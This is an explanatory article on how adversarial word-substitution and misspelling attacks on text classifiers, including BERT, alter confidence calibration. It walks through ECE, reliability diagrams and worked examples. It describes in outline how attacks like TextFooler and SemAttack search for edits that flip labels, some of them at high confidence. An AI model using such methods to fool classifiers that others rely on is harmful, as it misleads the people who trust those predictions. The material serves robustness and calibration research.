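# How adversarial attacks change the calibration of text classifiers: evidence from confidence histograms and reliability diagrams

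## How confidence is plotted and how texts are attacked

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A neural classifier also produces a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability that the label is right. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right.

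An adversarial attack edits a text, often by swapping in a synonym or a misspelling, to change the classifier's label without changing what the text means to a human reader. Attacks lower accuracy by design, but their effect on calibration is harder to predict. An edited text can receive the wrong label at 99% confidence or at 51%, and the difference matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which predictions a person should check. Researchers therefore measure calibration on both the original (clean) texts and the attacked versions. The change between the two is the calibration shift, which researchers usually examine with confidence histograms and reliability diagrams.

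### From a review to a confidence

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) illustrates an attack with a sentence from a standard collection of film reviews: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A classifier with two labels computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. Suppose the logits for this sentence are 2.0 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive" (all numbers in this example are invented). The classifier predicts the label with the larger logit, which here is "negative".

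The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum:

probability of label k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(0.5) is 1.65. They sum to 9.04, so "negative" has a probability of 0.82 and "positive" 0.18. The confidence is the larger of the two, 0.82. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) also defines confidence as the highest softmax score.

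The probabilities sum to 1, so the highest is at least 1 divided by the number of labels. Confidence therefore cannot fall below 0.5 with two labels or 0.25 with four. Temperature scaling, which divides both logits by the same positive number, changes the confidence of 0.82 but not the predicted label.

In most of the experiments, the logits come from either a recurrent network or a transformer. Both split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. A recurrent network then processes the tokens in order, updating a summary of the text at each step. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the summary for each label, and these sums are the logits. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that handles long texts better. A transformer processes all the tokens together.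 Each layer updates every token's numbers using information from all the other tokens, with weights that the network computes from the text itself. The last layer again produces one logit per label, typically from the numbers for a marker at the start of the text. The LSTM that Jin and colleagues attacked had a single layer with 150 hidden units and processed the text in both directions. Their transformer was BERT, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters and which Google had already trained on a large body of general text.

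### Building the two plots

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal definition. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the predicted label and P̂ for the confidence. Calibration is perfect when

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Researchers can't check this equation directly on a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two predictions have exactly the same value. Instead, they group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Ten predictions are enough to show the procedure, including one for the sentence above (review 6).

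| Review | Predicted label | True label | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | negative | 0.53 | no |
| 2 | negative | negative | 0.57 | yes |
| 3 | positive | positive | 0.64 | yes |
| 4 | negative | negative | 0.72 | yes |
| 5 | negative | positive | 0.78 | no |
| 6 | negative | negative | 0.82 | yes |
| 7 | positive | positive | 0.93 | yes |
| 8 | positive | positive | 0.95 | yes |
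| 9 | positive | negative | 0.97 | no |
| 10 | negative | negative | 0.99 | yes |

We use bins of width 0.1, each including its upper edge, and the five bins below 0.5 stay empty. For each of the other bins, we count the predictions and calculate their mean confidence and accuracy. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence.

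| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 | −0.36 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.75 | +0.21 |

The confidence histogram is a bar chart of the "Predictions" column, sometimes with each count divided by the total. The reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. In this example, the top bin's bar reaches 0.75, well below the diagonal, while the bar for 0.6–0.7 rises above it. Many published diagrams shade the gap between bar and diagonal red to highlight it.

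Two summary numbers come from the same table. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total. The example gives (2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.18 + 4 × 0.21) / 10, or about 0.20. Maximum calibration error is simply the largest absolute gap, 0.36. For comparison, Guo and colleagues used 15 bins on ordinary, unattacked test data and mostly found ECE between 4 and 10%, including 6.6% for an LSTM variant that sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

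Both numbers can be misleading. The maximum error of 0.36 comes from a single review, and if the classifier had got that review (review 3) wrong, the gap in its bin would be +0.64. Larger bins are steadier but can still be noisy. If a classifier is right 70% of the time in some region and 20 test texts fall there, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Text attack studies often use around 1,000 test texts, and most of these can fall into one or two bins, leaving few in the others, so an isolated tall or short bar in the middle of a diagram may be noise.

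ECE also discards the sign of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, a weakness that matters more when attacks are involved. Over all ten reviews, mean confidence is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.70, an overall gap of only +0.09. ECE is more than twice that because underconfidence in two bins adds to the total instead of cancelling overconfidence in the other three. An overconfident classifier and an underconfident one can therefore have the same ECE, which is one reason to look at the diagram as well. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks (2021)* includes reliability diagrams because they cover the whole range of confidence, which a single score does not.

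### Why one plot is not enough

Guo and colleagues point out that a reliability diagram does not show how many predictions lie behind each bar. With the five gaps in the table above, 1,000 predictions give an ECE of 0.21 if 960 are in the top bin and 10 are in each of the others. If the 960 are in the lowest bin instead, ECE falls to 0.06, but the reliability diagram stays the same. A confidence histogram shows how many predictions are in each bin but not whether they are correct, so it would look the same if all ten answers in the example were right or all ten were wrong.

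For this reason, Guo and colleagues placed the histogram above the diagram in their opening figure, which compares two image classifiers on the same data. Average confidence was close to accuracy for LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s. It was far above accuracy for the much deeper ResNet, even though the ResNet was more accurate. ECE was 4.9% for LeNet and 16.5% for the ResNet.

In their 2017 paper, Guo and colleagues trace the reliability diagram to a 1983 paper on comparing forecasters by the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, and to 2005 work by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks of the time gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two labels. Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks no longer did. They paired the reliability diagram with a confidence histogram, and studies of attacked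 classifiers need both plots.

### How an attack searches for an edit

Attacks on text are mostly searches through discrete edits, because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library of the same name, divides every such attack into four parts: a goal function that tests whether the attack has succeeded, usually by checking that the label has changed; a transformation that generates edits; constraints that rule out unacceptable edits; and a search method that selects which edits to try next.

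TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker cannot see inside the classifier but can submit texts and read the label and confidence scores it returns.

1. Rank the words. Delete each word in turn, submit what remains, and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion flips the label, add the rise in the new label's probability. Drop function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking.
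2. Take the highest-ranked word and collect up to 50 substitutes from a set of word embeddings built for finding synonyms.
3. Discard substitutes with a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the sentence and discard it if a separate sentence-encoding model rates the new sentence as too far in meaning from the old one.
4. Submit the surviving sentences to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop.
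5. If none does, keep the substitute that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and return to step 2 with the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

In the review about contrived situations, the search replaced "contrived" with "engineered", "situations" with "circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the classifier starts at 0.82 for "negative". "Engineered" might lower that to 0.68, "circumstances" to 0.57 and "fully" to 0.46. The label then flips to "positive" with a confidence of 0.54. TextFooler stops there, so in this example the wrong label is only slightly more probable than the right one.

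Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead, keeping the share of changed words the same, BERT still classified 68.3% of short film reviews correctly after the attack, against 11.5% with ranking. The meaning check weakens the attack but improves the substitutes. Without it, accuracy fell further, to 6.2%, but the substitutes were worse. In "a south of the border melrose place", the full attack replaced "place" with "spot", while the unchecked version used "mise". The search needed fairly few submissions, averaging 166 for reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words.

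At every step of the search, the attacker checks the classifier's probabilities and favors edits that lower the correct label's probability. These are the same probabilities that go into the histogram, so the attack both uses confidence and changes it.

### Five attacks that recur in the experiments

Besides TextFooler, four attacks published between 2018 and 2022 come up repeatedly. They differ mainly in where the substitutes come from.

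BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and has a BERT language model fill the blank, or has the model insert an extra word beside it. The results read more naturally than TextFooler's, but a fluent replacement can still reverse the meaning of a sentence. In "the food was good", for example, the model may well propose "bad" in place of "good". BAE therefore filters the proposals for similarity of meaning and, when it replaces a word, for part of speech too.

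Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. PWWS replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word senses. It ranks the words by combining how much each one influences the prediction with how much its best synonym would hurt the prediction.

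DeepWordBug, a character-level attack presented by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, scores the tokens in a text and misspells the important ones by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter. A swap, for example, turns "heart" into "herat". A person can easily miss the misspelling, but a classifier with a fixed vocabulary may treat "herat" as an unknown word and lose whatever "heart" contributed to its prediction.

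*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is the only white-box attack of the five, so the attacker has access to the classifier's parameters and gradients. It computes a small shift in the embeddings that would favour a wrong label, then replaces each affected token with the nearest permitted one: a typo, a WordNet synonym, or a word that BERT represents similarly in that context. A setting in the objective specifies how far the wrong label's logit should exceed the others, and a larger value pushes the attack towards more confident errors.

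### Counting successes

Two measures of an attack's strength are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an edit that changes the label. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right afterwards. If the attack leaves alone the texts that were wrong to begin with, the two are linked:

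adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy under four of the attacks for DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, classifying short film reviews. Accuracy fell from 89.0% on clean texts to 17.8% under TextFooler, 20.1% under DeepWordBug, 20.4% under PWWS and 31.4% under BAE. By the formula, TextFooler succeeded on 80% of the texts it could attack and BAE on 65%.

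Not all papers measure attack success the same way. Yang and colleagues attack only correctly classified texts and report the share of those that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. Wang and colleagues report the share of all attacked texts that the classifier gets wrong, which, taken literally, would include mistakes it already made on the clean texts. The difference is small for an accurate classifier and larger for a weak one, such as Wang and colleagues' five-star review classifier, which was right on only 70.6% of clean texts.

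### Does the original label still apply?

All of these counts, and the accuracy in every reliability diagram of attacked texts, depend on the assumption that the original label is still correct for the edited text. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one and the classifier predicts "negative" with 0.95 confidence, the prediction is correct. Scoring it against the old label adds an error to the top bin, so the diagram wrongly shows overconfidence.

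Studies disagree on how often attacks change a text's meaning. In 2019 Jin and colleagues had people label a shuffled mix of original film reviews and versions altered by their attack, TextFooler. The two versions received the same label 92% of the time. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that, on three datasets, annotators correctly identified the sentiment of 90 to 96% of the original texts but only 79 to 83% of TextFooler's versions and 84 to 85% of those made with BAE's word replacements. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human ratings of individual word substitutions with a probabilistic analysis of four attacks on BERT, and concluded that 96 to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning.

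The last figure reflects a stricter test than a diagram of sentiment predictions needs. The diagram requires only that the sentiment survive, and a poor synonym can spoil the meaning of a phrase while leaving a hostile review recognisably hostile. The annotators' scores are therefore the better guide. They dropped by 7 to 17 points between original and TextFooler texts, which suggests that most of the recorded errors are real and that a minority, perhaps one in ten, are doubtful. Bad labels alone could produce a small positive gap on attacked texts, but not a gap of 50 points.

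## What the arithmetic of binning predicts under attack

A successful attack turns a correct prediction into an error and changes the classifier's confidence. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, note that attacks on labels affect calibration through both changes, and that researchers often overlook this. Because a successful attack produces an error by definition, much of what the reliability diagram shows follows from arithmetic, and the main unknown is the classifier's confidence on the edited texts.

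### One classifier, two attacks

An invented classifier with two labels classifies 1,000 clean test texts. It gives 900 of them a confidence of 0.99 and gets 855 of those right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.75 and gets 65 right. The classifier is accurate and slightly overconfident. Its signed gaps, confidence minus accuracy, are 0.99 − 0.95 = +0.04 and 0.75 − 0.65 = +0.10, so ECE is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.046.

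An attack targets the 920 correctly classified texts and changes the predicted label of 828, a success rate of 90%. The other 92 keep their label and their confidence of 0.99. The attack skips the 80 texts that the classifier already got wrong, of which 45 have a confidence of 0.99 and 35 have a confidence of 0.75. Adversarial accuracy is 92 out of 1,000, or 9.2%.

Suppose a near-boundary attack leaves all the flipped texts at a confidence of 0.65, and a far-boundary attack leaves them at 0.95. The table below shows the results with bins of width 0.1. Each cell in the first three rows gives the number of texts, with the number classified correctly in brackets.

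| | Clean | Near-boundary attack | Far-boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 0.6–0.7 | 0 | 828 (0) | 0 |
| Bin 0.7–0.8 | 100 (65) | 35 (0) | 35 (0) |
| Bin 0.9–1.0 | 900 (855) | 137 (92) | 965 (92) |
| Mean confidence | 0.966 | 0.700 | 0.948 |
| Accuracy | 0.920 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| ECE | 0.046 | 0.608 | 0.856 |

In this example, the far-boundary attack harms calibration more than the near-boundary attack but is harder to see in the confidence histogram. The near-boundary attack moves the tall bar from the top bin to 0.6–0.7, which anyone monitoring the histogram would notice, even without knowing the true labels. The far-boundary attack only raises the top bar from 900 to 965, so the histogram looks almost unchanged, although accuracy in that bin drops from 95% to under 10%. The reliability diagram shows this drop, but drawing it requires the true labels.

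### Limits on ECE

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes ECE in a form that makes its limits easy to derive. For each text, let Z be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the confidence. Then

ECE = Σₘ (share of texts in bin m) × |mean of Z in bin m|

On successfully attacked texts, every prediction is wrong, so Z is minus the confidence, and ECE equals the mean confidence wherever the bin edges lie (0.65 or 0.95 in the example). ECE therefore has the same minimum as confidence, which is 1/K for K labels. For a two-label classifier, an ECE of 0.55 on these texts would be close to the minimum of 0.5. It would mean that the classifier gave the wrong label only slightly more probability, on average, than the correct one. Comparing that figure with one from a four-label task would be misleading, because the minimum there is 0.25. The reliability diagram adds no information for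 these texts, since every bar has zero height.

On a whole test set, the signed gaps, weighted by bin size, add up to mean confidence minus accuracy. Taking absolute values before adding can only keep the total the same size or increase it:

ECE ≥ |mean confidence − accuracy|

The two sides are equal when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign. All the gaps in the table are positive, so ECE under the far-boundary attack is mean confidence minus accuracy, or 0.948 − 0.092 = 0.856. The rise in ECE under each attack is therefore the drop in accuracy minus the drop in mean confidence. Both attacks cut accuracy by 0.828. The near-boundary attack also cut mean confidence by 0.266, so ECE rose by only 0.562. The far-boundary attack cut mean confidence by only 0.018, so ECE rose by 0.810.

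With K labels, mean confidence is at least 1/K, so ECE must be at least 1/K minus adversarial accuracy. This gives a lower bound on ECE even when a study reports only accuracy. The DeBERTa classifier that Raina and colleagues attacked had 17.8% accuracy under TextFooler on a two-label task, so its ECE on those texts was at least 0.322. Under BAE, with 31.4% accuracy, its ECE was at least 0.186. Temperature scaling could not have lowered either bound, because it changes neither accuracy nor the minimum possible confidence.

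The error rate also limits how much overconfidence can add to ECE. In an overconfident bin, the gap is confidence minus accuracy. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, this gap is at most 1 minus accuracy, which is the bin's error rate. Overconfident bins together therefore contribute no more to ECE than the overall error rate, which is 0.08 for the clean texts in the example and 0.908 after either attack.

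An accurate classifier can therefore have a low ECE on clean texts and still be very confident when it is wrong. In the example, mean confidence on the 80 clean errors is 0.885, while ECE is 0.046. In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real text classifiers. They compared fine-tuned transformers with logistic regression, an older and well-calibrated method. The transformers were markedly overconfident, yet they sometimes had the better ECE because correct predictions dominated the score. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, had the same weakness. Fonseca and colleagues propose a Balanced Brier Score that evens out the contributions of right and wrong predictions within each bin.

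An attack makes most predictions wrong, so ECE depends mainly on the confidence of those errors. Under the near-boundary attack, mean confidence on errors falls from 0.885 to 0.671, but the classifier makes over eleven times as many errors and ECE rises from 0.046 to 0.608. A rise in ECE therefore doesn't prove that an attack produces unusually confident errors. To test that, a study has to compare confidence on errors before and after the attack.

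These limits also explain why an attack that preserves the predicted labels behaves differently. It changes confidence but not accuracy, and may move confidence closer to accuracy. Emde and colleagues found a setting in which such an attack on images lowered ECE.

### Where the search stops

Whether real attacks resemble the near-boundary or the far-boundary column depends largely on the stopping rule. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) observed in *ADDMU* that most searches end as soon as the label changes. Most adversarial texts therefore lie near the decision boundary, where the two highest probabilities are close. They confirmed this by measuring the difference between those probabilities.

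The reason is easiest to see with two labels. Subtract the correct label's logit from the wrong label's logit. The result, the log-odds of the wrong label, is negative before the flip and positive after it. If the last edit raises the log-odds by d, they were below zero before the edit and must now lie between 0 and d. The confidence in the wrong label is therefore at most

1 / (1 + exp(−d))

After the last swap, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label can be at most 0.62 if that swap moves the log-odds by 0.5, 0.73 for a step of 1, 0.88 for a step of 2 and 0.95 for a step of 3. In the earlier film-review example, the last swap lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.57 to 0.46. That is a step of 0.44, which allows a confidence of at most 0.61, and the actual confidence was 0.54.

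One swap usually moves the log-odds only a little in a long review, where many words contribute to the prediction, but a single word can carry most of the evidence in a short text. A swap that took a text from 0.95 confidence in one label to 0.95 in the other would have to change the log-odds by about 5.9, which seems very unlikely in a 200-word review but possible in a six-word sentence. TextFooler's word ranking makes large changes more likely, and the substitute it keeps may not be the one that gives the smallest margin.

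A large step may also mean that the edit reversed the text's meaning. Yin and colleagues had annotators relabel adversarial texts made from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Their detector looks for signs that a classifier is uncertain, but does not use confidence directly. Annotators judged that the sentiment had changed in 14% of the BAE texts that the detector caught and 60% of those it missed. For TextFooler, the figures were 13% and 36%. These results suggest, indirectly, that doubtful labels are more common among high-confidence errors than among adversarial texts in general. If the top bin appears very badly calibrated, its labels are worth checking by hand.

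An attacker can also keep searching until the wrong label reaches a set probability. Yin and colleagues created far-boundary texts this way, using a threshold of 0.9 for two sets of reviews and one of news articles, and 0.7 for SNLI, where the classifier judges how two sentences are related. They chose these thresholds so that average confidence on the adversarial texts was about the same as on clean ones, as in the far-boundary column.

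The extra edits had little effect on quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, annotators rated how well the meaning was preserved at 3.96 for ordinary adversarial texts from SST-2 and 3.90 for far-boundary ones. On Yelp reviews, the ratings were 4.11 and 4.08. Each comparison used only 50 examples per attack, which may be too few to detect a small loss.

Continuing the same search past the decision boundary can't produce more successes than stopping there, since every text that reaches 0.9 confidence in the wrong label must have crossed the boundary first. But the longer search can do as much damage to calibration with fewer successes. If the texts it fails to flip stay at 0.99 confidence, the far-boundary attack in the example needs to flip only about 570 of the 920 texts to match the ECE of a near-boundary attack that flips 828.

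### Which texts enter the calculation

Researchers can calculate ECE on the whole test set, on the texts they attacked, or on only the texts on which the attack succeeded. The choice changes the result, even for the same classifier and attack.

| Texts included | Clean ECE | Near-boundary ECE | Far-boundary ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.608 | 0.856 |
| The 920 attacked | 0.027 | 0.586 | 0.854 |
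| The 828 successes | 0.029 | 0.650 | 0.950 |

Attacks usually start from texts the classifier labels correctly, so accuracy in the clean column is 100% by selection. Because the classifier's confidence is below 100%, every gap (confidence minus accuracy) is negative, and an overconfident classifier looks underconfident. Any calibration shift measured from this baseline would be misleading. Using the whole test set before and after the attack avoids the problem.

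Even the whole test set is an extreme case, because an attacker has tried to flip every text that the classifier got right. A deployed classifier would normally receive a mix of clean and attacked texts. The next table shows what happens as the attacked versions of the 1,000 texts make up a growing share of the traffic.

| Attacked share | Top-bin accuracy, near-boundary | Top-bin accuracy, far-boundary | ECE, near-boundary | ECE, far-boundary |
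|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 1% | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| 10% | 0.945 | 0.859 | 0.102 | 0.127 |
| 50% | 0.913 | 0.508 | 0.327 | 0.451 |
| 100% | 0.672 | 0.095 | 0.608 | 0.856 |

For fixed bins, the ECE of a mixture of clean and attacked texts is at most the weighted average of their separate ECEs. Here it equals that average because all the gaps are positive. If a bin were underconfident on clean texts and overconfident on attacked ones, the errors would partly cancel and the mixture's ECE would be lower than the average.

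At a 10% share, the two ECE values are fairly close, but the attacks have very different consequences. Suppose an organisation accepts any prediction with confidence above 0.9 without review and sends the rest to a person. On clean traffic, 5.0% of accepted predictions are wrong and 10% of texts need review. The near-boundary attack raises the error rate among accepted predictions only to 5.5%, but 17.6% of texts now need review. The far-boundary attack raises the error rate to 14.1%, while the share of texts needing review falls slightly, to about 9%.

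### Errors that bins conceal

The calculations above treat the confidence and accuracy of each bin as known and uniform, but in a real test set they are neither. Predictions within a bin differ, and opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 contains 200 clean texts at 0.69, all classified correctly, and 100 adversarial texts at 0.61, all misclassified. Mean confidence is 0.663 and accuracy is 0.667, so the top of the bar is almost on the diagonal. If a bin edge separated the two groups, their ECE would be 0.41. This cancellation requires a classifier that is underconfident on clean texts, which label smoothing can cause.

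Kumar, Liang and Ma prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates a classifier's true calibration error. They also show that, for any set of bins, the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, an image classifier's error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

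Wide bins can hide a problem even when overconfidence and underconfidence don't cancel within them. In traffic with a 10% share of far-boundary attacks, the top bin's accuracy of 0.859 averages two groups: flipped texts at 0.95 confidence, which are all wrong, and texts at 0.99, which are right 94.5% of the time. Narrower bins would leave ECE unchanged, since both groups are overconfident, but the reliability diagram would show a deep drop in accuracy near 0.95.

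### Errors that small samples create

Limited data can push ECE in the other direction. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will have bins that miss the diagonal by chance, and these gaps don't cancel because ECE averages their absolute values. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with a realistic spread of confidence and found that ECE was consistently well above zero with 200 samples and 15 equal-width bins. The gap due to chance in a bin averages roughly 0.8 times the standard error of the bin's accuracy. If the classifier in the worked example were perfectly calibrated, this would give it an ECE of about 0.006 with 1,000 texts and 0.013 with 200.

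Roelofs and colleagues found that the upward bias is worst for classifiers that are close to calibrated. The bias therefore inflates the clean baseline more than the attacked result and makes the calibration shift look slightly too small. *V-ECE* (2026), which replaces bins with a fitted curve, helps explain this. When the score uses absolute gaps, the estimate is wrong only where it gets the sign of a gap wrong, and these errors are larger where the true gap is larger. Many gaps on clean texts are near zero and could easily appear on the wrong side of the diagonal, whereas most gaps after a strong attack are too big for their signs to be in doubt.

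Using too few bins hides calibration errors, while using too many makes the estimate noisy. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived bounds on the bias for equal-width and equal-count bins, and the number of bins that minimises it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that the bias of a version of ECE based on squared gaps becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample size.

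Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives an explicit maximum for models that predict a continuous quantity:

maximum bins = n²ε⁴ / (8 × [Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)]²)

Here n is the sample size, ε is the calibration error that the test should detect, R is the acceptable sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, and Φ⁻¹ gives quantiles of the normal distribution. With an error of 0.127 and R = 0.1, the maximum is 303 bins for 5,000 samples but only 12 for 1,000. The formula does not carry over directly to text classifiers, whose confidence bunches near 1. Still, the maximum grows with the fourth power of ε, which suggests that fine bins can reveal the large gaps after an attack even when the sample is far too small to measure the smaller gaps on clean text with the same bins.

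### Equal-width or equal-count bins

Equal-width bins waste much of their resolution on modern classifiers. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates how most predictions fall in the last few bins, which then determine ECE, while empty bins contribute nothing. An alternative is to set the edges so that every bin contains the same number of predictions. Emde and colleagues call ECE computed this way AdaECE. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-count binning less biased than equal-width binning for every binned estimator they tested. The choice of binning method alone can change ECE. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the two methods gave values up to 0.037 apart for identical answers from a large language model, because the model's stated confidences clustered on a few numbers.

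The edges of equal-count bins depend on the data, so an attack that shifts confidence also shifts the bins, and a bar in the clean reliability diagram no longer covers the same confidence range as its counterpart in the attacked one. Equal-count bins are also useless for a confidence histogram, because all the bars have the same height by construction. Fixed equal-width bins suit both plots better, with ECE also computed on equal-count bins as a check.

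Smoother methods need similar care. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that reliability diagrams are sensitive to the choice of bins and suggests isotonic regression, which fits a curve on the assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues make the same assumption in a method that adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. They argue that this is reasonable when the test data resemble the training data. Far-boundary attacks can violate this assumption. When attacked inputs make up 10% of traffic, accuracy is 63% at a confidence of 0.75, zero at 0.95 and 94.5% at 0.99. An isotonic fit would replace the first two accuracies with a single value of 33%, hiding the drop that the attack caused.

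### How much uncertainty to report

A bar without an interval can look more precise than it is. In the near-boundary column of the worked example, 92 of the 137 predictions in the top bin are correct, which gives an accuracy of 67% with a 95% interval from about 59 to 75%. All 35 predictions in the 0.7–0.8 bin are wrong, but the 95% interval for its accuracy still extends to 10%.

For ECE as a whole, Roelofs and colleagues estimated by simulation that detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 samples, and that fewer than 500 samples reliably reveal only errors above 10%. These figures are a rough guide because they come from simulated confidences and a score based on squared gaps. Still, they suggest that a test set of 1,000 texts is easily large enough to detect an attack that raises ECE from 0.05 to 0.6, but too small to establish that one defence is two points better calibrated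 than another.

Researchers often obtain intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test set with replacement and recalculating the score. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, found that these intervals miss the true value too often when models are nearly calibrated. Their score is the square root of the average squared gap, and its estimate behaves differently when the true error is zero, partly because an error cannot be negative. They developed an interval that allows for this. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 2.97 to 11.30%, which implies miscalibration. The new interval was 0 to 8.27%, so the model could have been perfectly calibrated. For a badly calibrated image classifier, with an error of 20.35%, their 90% interval was narrower, from 19.55 to 21.13%.

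*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) derives an upper bound on the calibration error of classifiers with two labels. It calls the usual binned estimate "notoriously unreliable" as a measure of the original classifier's error, because different bins give different answers. The bound assumes a limit on how much the accuracy curve moves up and down in total. Unlike isotonic regression, this assumption allows for the notch that a far-boundary attack can create in the curve.

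## Attack experiments on fine-tuned transformers

Fine-tuning takes a transformer trained on general text and trains it further on labelled examples of one task. The resulting classifiers are usually accurate, but they can be overconfident even on clean text, so an attack often worsens existing overconfidence.

### Calibration before an attack

In 2020, Shrey Desai and Greg Durrett tested BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, on three language tasks. Both models were fairly well calibrated on test data similar to their training data, and less so on data from other sources. Some later measurements show worse calibration. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 0.107 for BERT over three tasks, including 0.082 on MNLI, where the classifier judges how two sentences are related.

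*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports lower figures for BERT, apparently on clean text. ECE was 0.039 on AG News (news articles with four topic labels) and 0.063 on IMDB (long film reviews). These figures are small partly because such classifiers are rarely wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the error rate. In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) attacked BERT classifiers that had error rates of 5.8% on AG News and 8.1% on IMDB. If the classifiers in the first study were about as accurate, their ECE was about two thirds of the maximum that overconfidence could produce on AG News, and just under four fifths on IMDB.

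Fonseca and colleagues described this masking effect in 2026. Their Balanced Brier Score showed much poorer calibration in fine-tuned transformers than ECE did, and the calibration curves were consistent with that score.

A classifier can also have a low ECE while relying on shortcuts, which are cues that happen to predict the label in a dataset. A classifier that labels every review containing "masterpiece" as positive will be right, and reasonably confident, as long as the test reviews use the word sincerely. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed so that such cues fail. For example, some pairs share most of their words although one sentence does not follow from the other. Hossain and colleagues found that the main failure on HANS was overconfident errors on pairs of this kind. An attack that replaces a cue word could plausibly expose the same reliance on shortcuts.

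### How confident the errors are

The most direct evidence on attacked texts comes from Yang and colleagues, who in 2022 attacked BERT with TextFooler, BAE and SemAttack. They used 1,000 test texts from each dataset and reported mean confidence on the successful attacks. The table gives their results for standard BERT and average text lengths from Yin and colleagues. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, Yelp contains restaurant reviews, and SNLI, like MNLI, contains sentence pairs.

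| Dataset | Labels | Average length (words) | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 19.2 | 78% | 87% | 80% |
| Yelp | 2 | 152.8 | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| AG News | 4 | 35.5 | 59% | 61% | 62% |
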